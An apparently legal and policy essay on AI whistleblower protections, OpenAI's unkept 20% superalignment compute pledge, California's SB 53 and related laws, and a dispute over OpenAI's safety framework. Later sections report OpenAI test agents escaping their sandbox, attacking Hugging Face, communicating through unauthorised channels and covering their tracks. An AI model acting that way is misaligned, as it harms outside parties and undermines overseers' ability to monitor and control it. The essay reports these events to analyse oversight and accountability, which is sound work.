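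Markov worked for a competitor, which might lead a reader to discount his declaration, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he had written about Altman. Musk later lost the case, according to a video caption in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO* (Grinstein, 2026). Musk's claims were about OpenAI's original mission, so the result does not settle whether Altman lied to his staff about the exit agreements.

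### Federal protection for AI whistleblowers

As of early December 2026, no federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. The SEC's whistleblower programme protects employees from retaliation if they tell the agency that their company misled investors, even if the company is private. It does not protect employees who tell only their manager, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that they must report to the SEC first. Some states, including California, have their own laws.

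An employee who reports a danger has much less protection than one who reports a violation. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. Federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they work for the government.

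The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), proposed by Grassley and five senators from both parties, would extend that standard to AI companies. In Office of Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, he cited the chilling effect of AI companies' restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. The bill would cover current and former staff who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. She would need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and the company could not force the dispute into private arbitration.

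The bill would make misstatement claims less necessary, because an employee who feared that a model could escape its test environment could report that danger without first looking for an investor the company had misled. But the bill would probably not cover highly speculative fears. It would protect reports to the government and to managers, which would be little help to someone who took her evidence to a newspaper, as Haugen did.

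The Senate sent the bill to a committee in May 2025 and had taken no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. By mid-October, the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but Congress had not enacted one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections.

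*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers after the company dismissed safety researchers. The same month, Trahan and two colleagues introduced a bill to protect whistleblowers at companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates (Office of Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The FTC enforces the federal law against deceiving consumers, so the bill could protect an insider who reported that an AI company had misled its users, whether or not it had also misled its investors.

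## OpenAI's pledge of 20 per cent of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. Less than a year later, people with inside knowledge of the research said the company had broken its promise. Those who spoke to Fortune withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or the vested equity that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk.

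Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, announced the pledge in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that they had no way of controlling a superintelligence, meaning an AI system much smarter than people, and that such a system could lead to human extinction. They would lead a new Superalignment team that would try to solve the problem within four years. Over those four years, OpenAI would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" into this effort. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips (GPUs) that train and run AI models.

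The words "secured to date" limited the pledge to a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, however much the company bought later. In *24*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk (Filan, 2023), Leike said the phrase covered all the compute OpenAI had access to plus everything it had ordered. When Filan asked whether the company would keep to the same proportion as it acquired more, Leike said it would depend on how things went.

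OpenAI also promised the compute for work on a problem rather than to a particular team. It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". In August 2023 Leike told another podcast host, Rob Wiblin, that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". For example, his team might develop a method, and another team might then use most of the compute to apply it on a large scale.

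Others soon left these limits out when describing the pledge. Wiblin introduced that interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". The South China Morning Post had described the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power, and in 2026 Tech Brew still wrote that OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its compute to the team.

### What insiders said the team received

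Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", as Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reported. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Leike made the complaint under his own name and knew better than almost anyone how much computing power the team had received, but he gave no figures.

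Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, who all said that the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. According to these sources, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped decide on them. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Fortune.

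In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one of the six said that the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. About 25 people were left on the team when OpenAI disbanded it.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker gave more precise figures in April 2026, in an account Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1 and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

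These sources may overlap, so adding them up could count the same person twice. OODA Loop also carried an account from a team member, who said in May 2024 that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person could be one of Fortune's six, and some of the six could be among The New Yorker's four. The accounts agree with each other, and OpenAI has published no allocation figures that would contradict them.

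### What 20% could mean

One of Fortune's sources said nobody had ever given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The company could then have meant any of these:

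| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the chips, all the time | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth of one year's work, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of one year's work, mostly at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

Now suppose that new chips had raised OpenAI's total to 300 units a year by the spring of 2024. The 1 to 2% that The New Yorker reported would be 3 to 6 units a year. That is far below 20, about the same as 5, and more than the 2 units due in the first year of the late schedule.

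Even a company that gave 20 units a year would have been giving only 6.7% of its total by then. Comparing "20% promised" with "1 to 2% delivered" makes the shortfall look like a factor of 10 to 20, when in this example it is about 3 to 7, which would still be very large.

Under the 5-unit interpretation, OpenAI could have kept its pledge only if its compute grew quickly. Five units is 2% of 250 units and 1% of 500. The team existed for only about ten months, so in that time OpenAI's total compute would have had to grow to between two and a half and five times its original size. Outsiders don't know whether it grew that much.

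If the insiders counted chips, and the team's old chips did half as much work as the average chip, 3 to 6 units would amount to 1.5 to 3. But the reported figures leave out other teams' work on aligning superintelligence, which would count towards the pledge and could raise the total.

Leike's own explanations make a late schedule less absurd than it looks. He planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research, then run it on a huge scale. He told Filan that the team still had a lot of work to do to learn how to use the compute wisely, and that it might need much less than the full amount. A sensible manager might have held back most of the chips until the team had something worth running on them.

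But the insiders describe a team that kept asking for more chips, which it wouldn't have done if it had been waiting for a good use for them. If OpenAI had planned to give the problem 5 units a year, or to give it most of the compute in 2026, somebody could have told Leike so when he complained. Murati reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic. That is a strange thing to say about 5% of the compute secured by July 2023, but it makes much more sense if she also understood the pledge as a fifth of the chips, all the time.

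The accounts therefore suggest that OpenAI did not manage its compute according to any version of the pledge, but they do not prove that it broke the literal terms. The four years end in July 2027, and by then the promise may be easy to keep. If OpenAI's total had grown to 3,000 units a year, for instance, it could supply all 80 units of the most generous version in a single year with less than 3% of its compute. It would then be keeping the promise after disbanding the team it had called its main bet, with little of the four years left to use the results.

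### A broken promise and a false one

The pledge was a promise about the future, so whether it was a misstatement depends on what OpenAI knew when it made it. Even if OpenAI later gave the problem almost no computing power, that alone would not show that the pledge was a misstatement.

Suppose a chief executive promises safety researchers 20 units of computing power a year and includes them in the next quarter's budget. Two months later, a new chatbot attracts ten times as many users as she expected, and she cuts the researchers to 3 units to keep it running. She has broken her promise, but she told the truth about her plans. Now suppose her head of research had warned her, a week before the announcement, that training the next model would take every chip the company had. If she believed him and promised the 20 units anyway, the promise was false when she made it.

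A promise can fall between honest and dishonest if the executive who made it sincerely intended to keep it but never asked anybody whether the company could spare the chips. People who hear a precise figure like 20% will assume that somebody has done the arithmetic, much as the investors in *Omnicare* could assume that a company had some basis for its opinion about the law. Whether a promise was sincere also matters outside court, where the safe harbor for forward-looking statements is no defence. A company that breaks a sincere promise may have poor priorities, but if it never meant to keep the promise, people should also discount its next one.

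The evidence about what OpenAI intended in July 2023 is mixed.

Murati's remark is the strongest evidence against the company, because "never" includes the day of the announcement. But it is a paraphrase of a private conversation, and she made the remark after the team had run short of chips. People often decide in hindsight that a failed plan was always hopeless. To show that the pledge was false, an insider would need a statement from before 5 July 2023, by Murati or somebody else who controlled the chips, that OpenAI could not or would not provide them.

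The missing formula also counts against OpenAI, though less. A company that seriously planned to hand over a fifth of its compute would have had to decide what it was a fifth of, and when. OpenAI apparently told the team neither, which suggests carelessness at least. But only one of Fortune's sources described this problem, and Leike did have a clear answer about what the fifth was a fifth of.

Leike's interview with Filan is evidence of sincerity. Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike replied that the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger one might make people ask, "Can OpenAI actually realistically do this". He had evidently thought about whether the company could keep the promise, and he believed it could.

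Leike did not control OpenAI's chips. He and Sutskever signed the announcement, and they later went without the compute themselves. Both could have been sincere even if the executives above them did not intend to deliver it. A claim that OpenAI lied has to be about what those executives knew, and the interviews with Leike contain very little evidence about that.

Knowing when the shortage began would help to show whether OpenAI never meant to keep its promise or abandoned it later. Five of Fortune's sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. This sounds as if OpenAI dropped the promise when circumstances changed. Another source disagreed and said that the team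 had been short of compute from the start, which fits better with a promise that nobody meant to keep. Both accounts could be partly right if an early shortage got worse after November 2023.

OpenAI's quarterly budgets could probably settle whether the promise was sincere. If the summer 2023 budget allocated 2% to the team and nobody had drawn up a plan to increase it, that would support the source who blamed the company from the start. If it allocated 15 or 20% and later budgets cut that share, the promise was probably sincere. At least some of the insiders must have known roughly what those budgets contained, but none has published one.

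Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". This gives OpenAI a motive for making a promise it didn't intend to keep, but a sincere promise would have kept researchers just as well. Mowshowitz put the passage under the heading "Superalignment Was Always Fake", which goes further than the evidence he quotes. Nobody has produced a record from before the announcement that shows an executive planning to withhold the computing power.

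Leike's remark is better evidence that the audience cared about the pledge, which is another part of a misstatement claim. OpenAI ended the announcement by inviting machine-learning researchers to apply for jobs. Someone choosing between employers would want to know whether her team would get a fifth of the company's chips, and she might have turned down more money elsewhere. Investors are a less natural audience. The New Yorker put the potential value of the promised compute at more than a billion dollars, and some investors would presumably have been relieved to learn that OpenAI was using it on products. A securities lawyer would need to find an investor who had wanted the money spent on safety, or who thought that neglecting safety endangered the business.

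### How OpenAI restated the pledge in 2024

In July 2024, five U.S. senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to honour the commitment, what percentage it was using. This wording let OpenAI answer yes without giving the percentage.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment for safety work across the company. The next day, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company, "as we said last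 july".

Readers can compare these two public statements without an insider's help. Kwon had a point about the teams, since OpenAI had written in 2023 that it expected many of them to contribute, and Leike had told Wiblin much the same. But OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, not for safety in general, and had described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer.

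The change could greatly affect how much computing power counts toward the pledge. Suppose OpenAI gives 4 units of computing power a year to research on superintelligence and 18 to testing its next model and stopping people from misusing ChatGPT. Under Altman's wording, all 22 units count and OpenAI has more than kept its promise, but under the July 2023 wording only the 4 units for superintelligence research count.

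Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which makes the commitment sound larger than it was. A short social media post leaves little room for such details, so he may have been careless rather than deceitful. Still, he was describing his own company's statement from a year earlier, and he got the commitment's purpose wrong.

Kwon's assurance may be a better subject for a misstatement claim than the original pledge, because it concerned the present. If OpenAI was upholding the commitment on 31 July 2024, its allocation records should show some compute going to the problem, or at least a plan to provide it later. An employee with those records could check what he wrote without having to work out what anyone intended in 2023. But because the pledge had no schedule, OpenAI could put off providing nearly all of the compute until the final year and still say in every earlier year that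 it was upholding the commitment.

### What would make such a pledge checkable

A company could avoid most of these arguments by specifying the base, the period, the schedule, which work counts and how it will publish the allocation when it makes the pledge. In the units used above, OpenAI could have written: "We have chips that can do 100 units of work a year. In every quarter until June 2027, we will give 5 units to research on aligning superintelligence, and we will publish the amount used within a month of the quarter's end." Anyone could then have seen by the end of 2023 whether the company was falling behind.

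Companies have commercial reasons to hide how much compute they own. But OpenAI could have called its July 2023 total 100, as in the example, and reported everything relative to that without revealing how many chips it had. An outside auditor could check the real figures in private. The auditor would also need to check which chips the researchers got, because older chips do less computing per hour.

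The original pledge said what the 20 per cent was a share of and set a period of four years, but it had no schedule or published allocation. The 2024 version was vaguer: Kwon still said what the 20 per cent was a share of but replaced the four years with an unspecified number of years, and Altman's post left out both details. Neither man gave a schedule or said how much of the pledged computing power OpenAI had already used.

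A later OpenAI pledge is much easier to check, although it is in money rather than compute. In February 2026, according to Business Today (2026), the company said it would provide $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The sum is fixed, and the organisations running the fund will know whether it arrives. It is also less than 1% of the value of the compute promised in 2023, which The New Yorker put at a billion dollars or more. OpenAI's only statement about its internal research in the grant announcement was that it devotes "much of our internal alignment effort" to methods that can keep pace with more capable models. The company did not say how large that effort is or how much compute it receives.

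## Safety commitments: what AI companies published and what insiders reported

No law required OpenAI to keep its promise of computing power. An AI company that ignored its own safety framework might embarrass itself, but it usually broke no law unless it had also misled investors or customers. The law on safety frameworks changed on 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.

### How a framework can lead to a false statement

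Most frameworks mix descriptions with rules. Suppose an AI company publishes these two sentences in January: "Our staff watch every model test around the clock. We will not release a model that can carry out cyberattacks until outside experts have checked its safeguards."

The sentence about staff describes the present, so if nobody watches the tests at weekends, it is false on the day the company publishes it, and an employee could prove that with the staff rota. The sentence about outside experts is a promise. If the company releases such a model in June without the check, it breaks that promise, but as with the computing pledge, this does not show the company was insincere in January.

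Companies usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each new model. Suppose a company falsely writes in one of these reports, "We followed our safety framework." An insider will often do better to challenge that claim than the framework itself, because the claim is about what the company has already done, and the company cannot defend it by saying that its plans changed later.

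An outsider who compares the framework with the safety report may notice that the report never mentions outside experts. But if the report falsely states that experts checked the safeguards, an outsider will probably believe it.

### What the state laws prohibit

SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest rules are for large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces the central provisions. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, and the law prohibits two kinds of false statement:

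- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk that its models pose, or about how it manages that risk.
- No large developer may make one about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework".

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

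The ban exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest belief is not enough. An executive who sincerely says that her company followed its framework, but never asked the safety team, could still put the company in breach. This standard is much easier for the state to meet than scienter. The state also does not have to find an investor who bought shares or a customer who lost money.

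A company that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation, even if it says nothing about the breach. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, whether a large developer makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2% of revenue. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so it would not protect a company that broke its framework by honest mistake.

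Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they added the good-faith exception, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, so an insider with proof of a false statement has to persuade that office to act.

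A company can also lower its standards legally, as long as it publishes the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. In the example above, the company could have removed the rule about outside experts in May and released its model in June without breaking any commitment.

The law also requires developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm. Such a report would help anyone making a misstatement claim to show what the company knew and when. But the public will see only anonymised summaries, which the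 office will publish each year from 2027.

According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, SB 53 protects employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, but the law does not protect them if they go to a newspaper. It also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer with other duties who sees an alarming test result may have to rely on other laws.

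The protection for reporting violations partly solves a problem that Bullock and Arnold described in 2025. At the time, a developer might have been able to misrepresent its safety tests to the public without breaking any law. Today, a developer that misrepresented a catastrophic risk would probably be breaking California law, and a safety researcher could report it without first finding an investor the company had misled.

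New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers in New York will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The state's attorney general will be able to sue over false statements as well as missing reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, large developers will also need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits could matter more than the fines, because an auditor should be able to compare a company's published framework with its internal records, which outsiders cannot do.

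### What outsiders can check

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine others joined them over the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies on eight commitments, based only on the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%.

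The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company scored zero if it had published nothing that earned points, even if its security was excellent. A company could also score well by publishing an impressive description of security measures that its staff ignored.

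Scores like these are therefore best at testing promises to publish something. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety report until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at an international summit in Seoul, which Google denied. That dispute was about what Google had committed to publish and when. In both cases, outsiders could check the publication dates without help from an insider.

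OpenAI's high score in 2025 says little about how well it contained its models in 2026, because containment happens inside the company.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came from outsiders comparing public documents. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main set of safety rules.

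The framework requires extra safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it did not need the safeguards. In the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, it wrote that they apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. OpenAI believed the model lacked this ability. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report.

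The disagreement can be put as two rules:

- On the Midas Project's reading, a model with high cybersecurity risk needs the safeguards.
- On OpenAI's reading, a model needs them if it has both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy.

On the first reading, OpenAI appears to have broken its framework, since its defence is that the safeguards were unnecessary. On the second, whether it complied depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI's evidence on that is incomplete. The company has said it has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

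Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling the rule ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed it. The timing looks bad, because OpenAI published its clarification alongside a model whose release complied only under the more lenient reading. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. But no earlier model had reached the high category for cybersecurity, so OpenAI's staff may not have noticed a problem with the wording until then.

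Internal records could show whether they had, but no insider has published them. The most useful would be drafts of the framework and records of discussions in the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that OpenAI said had confirmed its judgment about autonomy. If members of that group assumed in January that the model needed the safeguards, and somebody found the more lenient reading a week before the release, the company's explanation would look like an excuse. If the people who wrote the framework had always meant the two conditions to apply together, OpenAI's fault would be poor drafting at most.

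OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. Even if that statement was wrong, the good-faith exception might protect it, since a company can reasonably misread an ambiguous rule. The exception would not protect OpenAI against the separate charge that it broke its framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required, much as it would interpret a contract.

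The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it when it likes.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's rules. The company said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond what the law requires. The separation could make future accusations harder to prove, because if OpenAI breaks a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it can argue that the rule was never part of the framework that California requires it to follow.

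OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released to the public, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases". Two months later, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing internally.

### OpenAI's assurances about models under test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well some of its models could hack. For an accurate result, it switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models were running AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a long time without human help. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, known as a sandbox, but the agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

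California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* combines three kinds of claim, which could succeed or fail separately. The first concerns a harm that has already happened, the attack on Hugging Face. The second concerns the risk that agents could disrupt power grids or hospitals, which NPR found in the complaint. Third, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it controlled its models.

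The table sets OpenAI's assurances, as the complaint describes them, against what is known or alleged about its tests.

| OpenAI's assurance | Evidence or allegation against it | Who knew, and when |
|---|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly during development | E-mails in which two employees warned that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models under test | The employees and the executives who answered them, months before the attack |
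| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | The state's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped | Disputed: OpenAI says it learned of the escape only when Hugging Face reported the attack |
| Its test environments could keep models from causing damage outside | The state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents over 80 times | OpenAI, by November 2026, and perhaps much earlier in some cases |

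The e-mails are the only item in the table that came from insiders. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of an article by The New York Times, reports that two employees wrote to top executives with concerns about monitoring. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The Times saw the messages, but relied on the workers for the claim that OpenAI then added no new security measures.

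This is better evidence of knowledge than most of what Haugen had, because the warning reached people near the top of the company and they replied. The executives could have disagreed with the two employees in good faith, like the senior lawyers who overrule a junior colleague in the *Omnicare* example. But according to the Times, their answer was about the schedule. If they had thought the monitoring was adequate, they would probably have said so.

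The published account omits the executives' names and the dates of the e-mails, and Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed many of the claims against Meta over similar gaps. The dates are especially important because an assurance that the same executives approved after the e-mails would be much harder to excuse than one that OpenAI published before them, which may have been an honest mistake.

The exact wording of OpenAI's assurances also matters, but the complaint's opening paragraphs paraphrase them. The state accepts that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, and a statement about those models could be true even if nobody was watching an experimental one. The state says the assurances covered all of development, including tests in sandboxes. If OpenAI's published wording was that broad, the comparison is fairly simple.

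The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, one of these policies was the Preparedness Framework, which called for continuous monitoring. If so, the framework serves as a public statement about what OpenAI did, like the January document in the example above.

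#### What OpenAI did not notice

The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different accusations. If staff saw that agents had escaped and did nothing, OpenAI knew its controls had failed. If staff never noticed, OpenAI did not know, but its oversight can hardly have been constant.

By OpenAI's own account, KQED reports, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. This makes it less likely that executives were lying about the escape while it was going on. It also suggests that the company was not watching closely, which the state must show to prove that an assurance of close oversight was false.

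That could be enough under California's Unfair Competition Law, but a securities case would need more, such as the e-mails. In July, after the attack, OpenAI wrote that the incident pointed to a need to strengthen "monitoring during internal testing". This supports the view that the monitoring had been inadequate, but it came too late to show what anyone knew beforehand.

The state might still struggle to show that the assurances misled customers, since someone who pays for ChatGPT may not care how OpenAI tests a different, unreleased model. A business that gives OpenAI's agents access to its computer systems probably would care. The state could also rely on the Nike case if OpenAI used the assurances to promote sales.

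#### The 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Whether this shows that the company knew its assurances were false depends on when it found the incidents. After the attack, OpenAI began to review its agents' past activities and notify the organisations they had affected. If it discovered 70 of the incidents in that review, they show that its containment was poor, but not that anyone knew this in June. If staff had already recorded 70 of them by June, executives would have had great difficulty explaining an assurance that the sandboxes were secure.

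The number also means little without a definition of loss of control, since an agent that reaches a single unauthorised web page and one that breaks into a hospital's database might each count as one case. A rate would help too, because 80 incidents in 1,000 tests would be alarming in a different way from 80 in 10 million. The state says it asked for details and that OpenAI refused to give them. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

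A newspaper had seen e-mails between employees and executives about monitoring while the state, by its own account, was still struggling to get detailed records of the incidents.

OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who said that the company had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and took misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) seriously. He also said that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. This is a fair complaint about whom California chose to sue, but it does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misled people, because problems with other companies' sandboxes would not make OpenAI's assurance about its own sandboxes true.

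The California complaint makes its allegations on "information and belief", the usual phrase for things a plaintiff has reason to believe but does not know first-hand. The Florida Attorney General was more precise in a suit filed against OpenAI in June, making his allegations about the company's public statements on "personal knowledge" and all the others on "information and belief". Anyone can know what a company said in public, but usually only an insider has first-hand knowledge of the rest.

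### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI let two outside groups see some of its internal records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published a report in August 2026.

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI arranged conversations with its staff. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that nearly all of the data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. Redwood took no payment.

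The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in connection with the attack. The investigators did not assess:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the agents had compromised computer systems;
- whether OpenAI had investigated the incident well or planned adequate repairs;
- whether the claims in OpenAI's own report and conference presentation were true.

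The agreement therefore did not cover almost anything that a misstatement claim would need. An investigator can learn from a transcript what an agent did, but not whether an executive had read a warning about monitoring. The report neither clears nor condemns OpenAI on whether it told the truth about its oversight.

The one-week window also left out events that could be relevant to what OpenAI knew. In its conference presentation, the company said agents had been communicating through unauthorised channels during training since May, two months before the attack. This is evidence of when the behaviour began, but OpenAI may not have discovered it until it looked back in the summer.

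The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to search training data automatically to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Such searches would help check the figure of 80, but they would not show what executives knew. To learn that, investigators would have to read the executives' messages and interview the staff who had warned them.

Even so, Greenblatt called OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, and few companies have let outsiders read their models' raw reasoning after an embarrassing failure. On 12 September Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, including the investigators' former technical contact. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that after the dismissals OpenAI said it still stood by Altman's promise.

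### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

KQED concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law requires reports only of incidents that injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This is probably the company's best reading of the law, but the text leaves some room for another.

Mayer Brown lists one type of reportable incident that requires no injury, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior" are exempt. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and NPR reports that the agents attempted to cover their tracks. A lawyer could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI during a test not designed to elicit deception. OpenAI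 could answer that Greenblatt and his colleagues found the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that an attack on one company's servers falls far short of killing 50 people.

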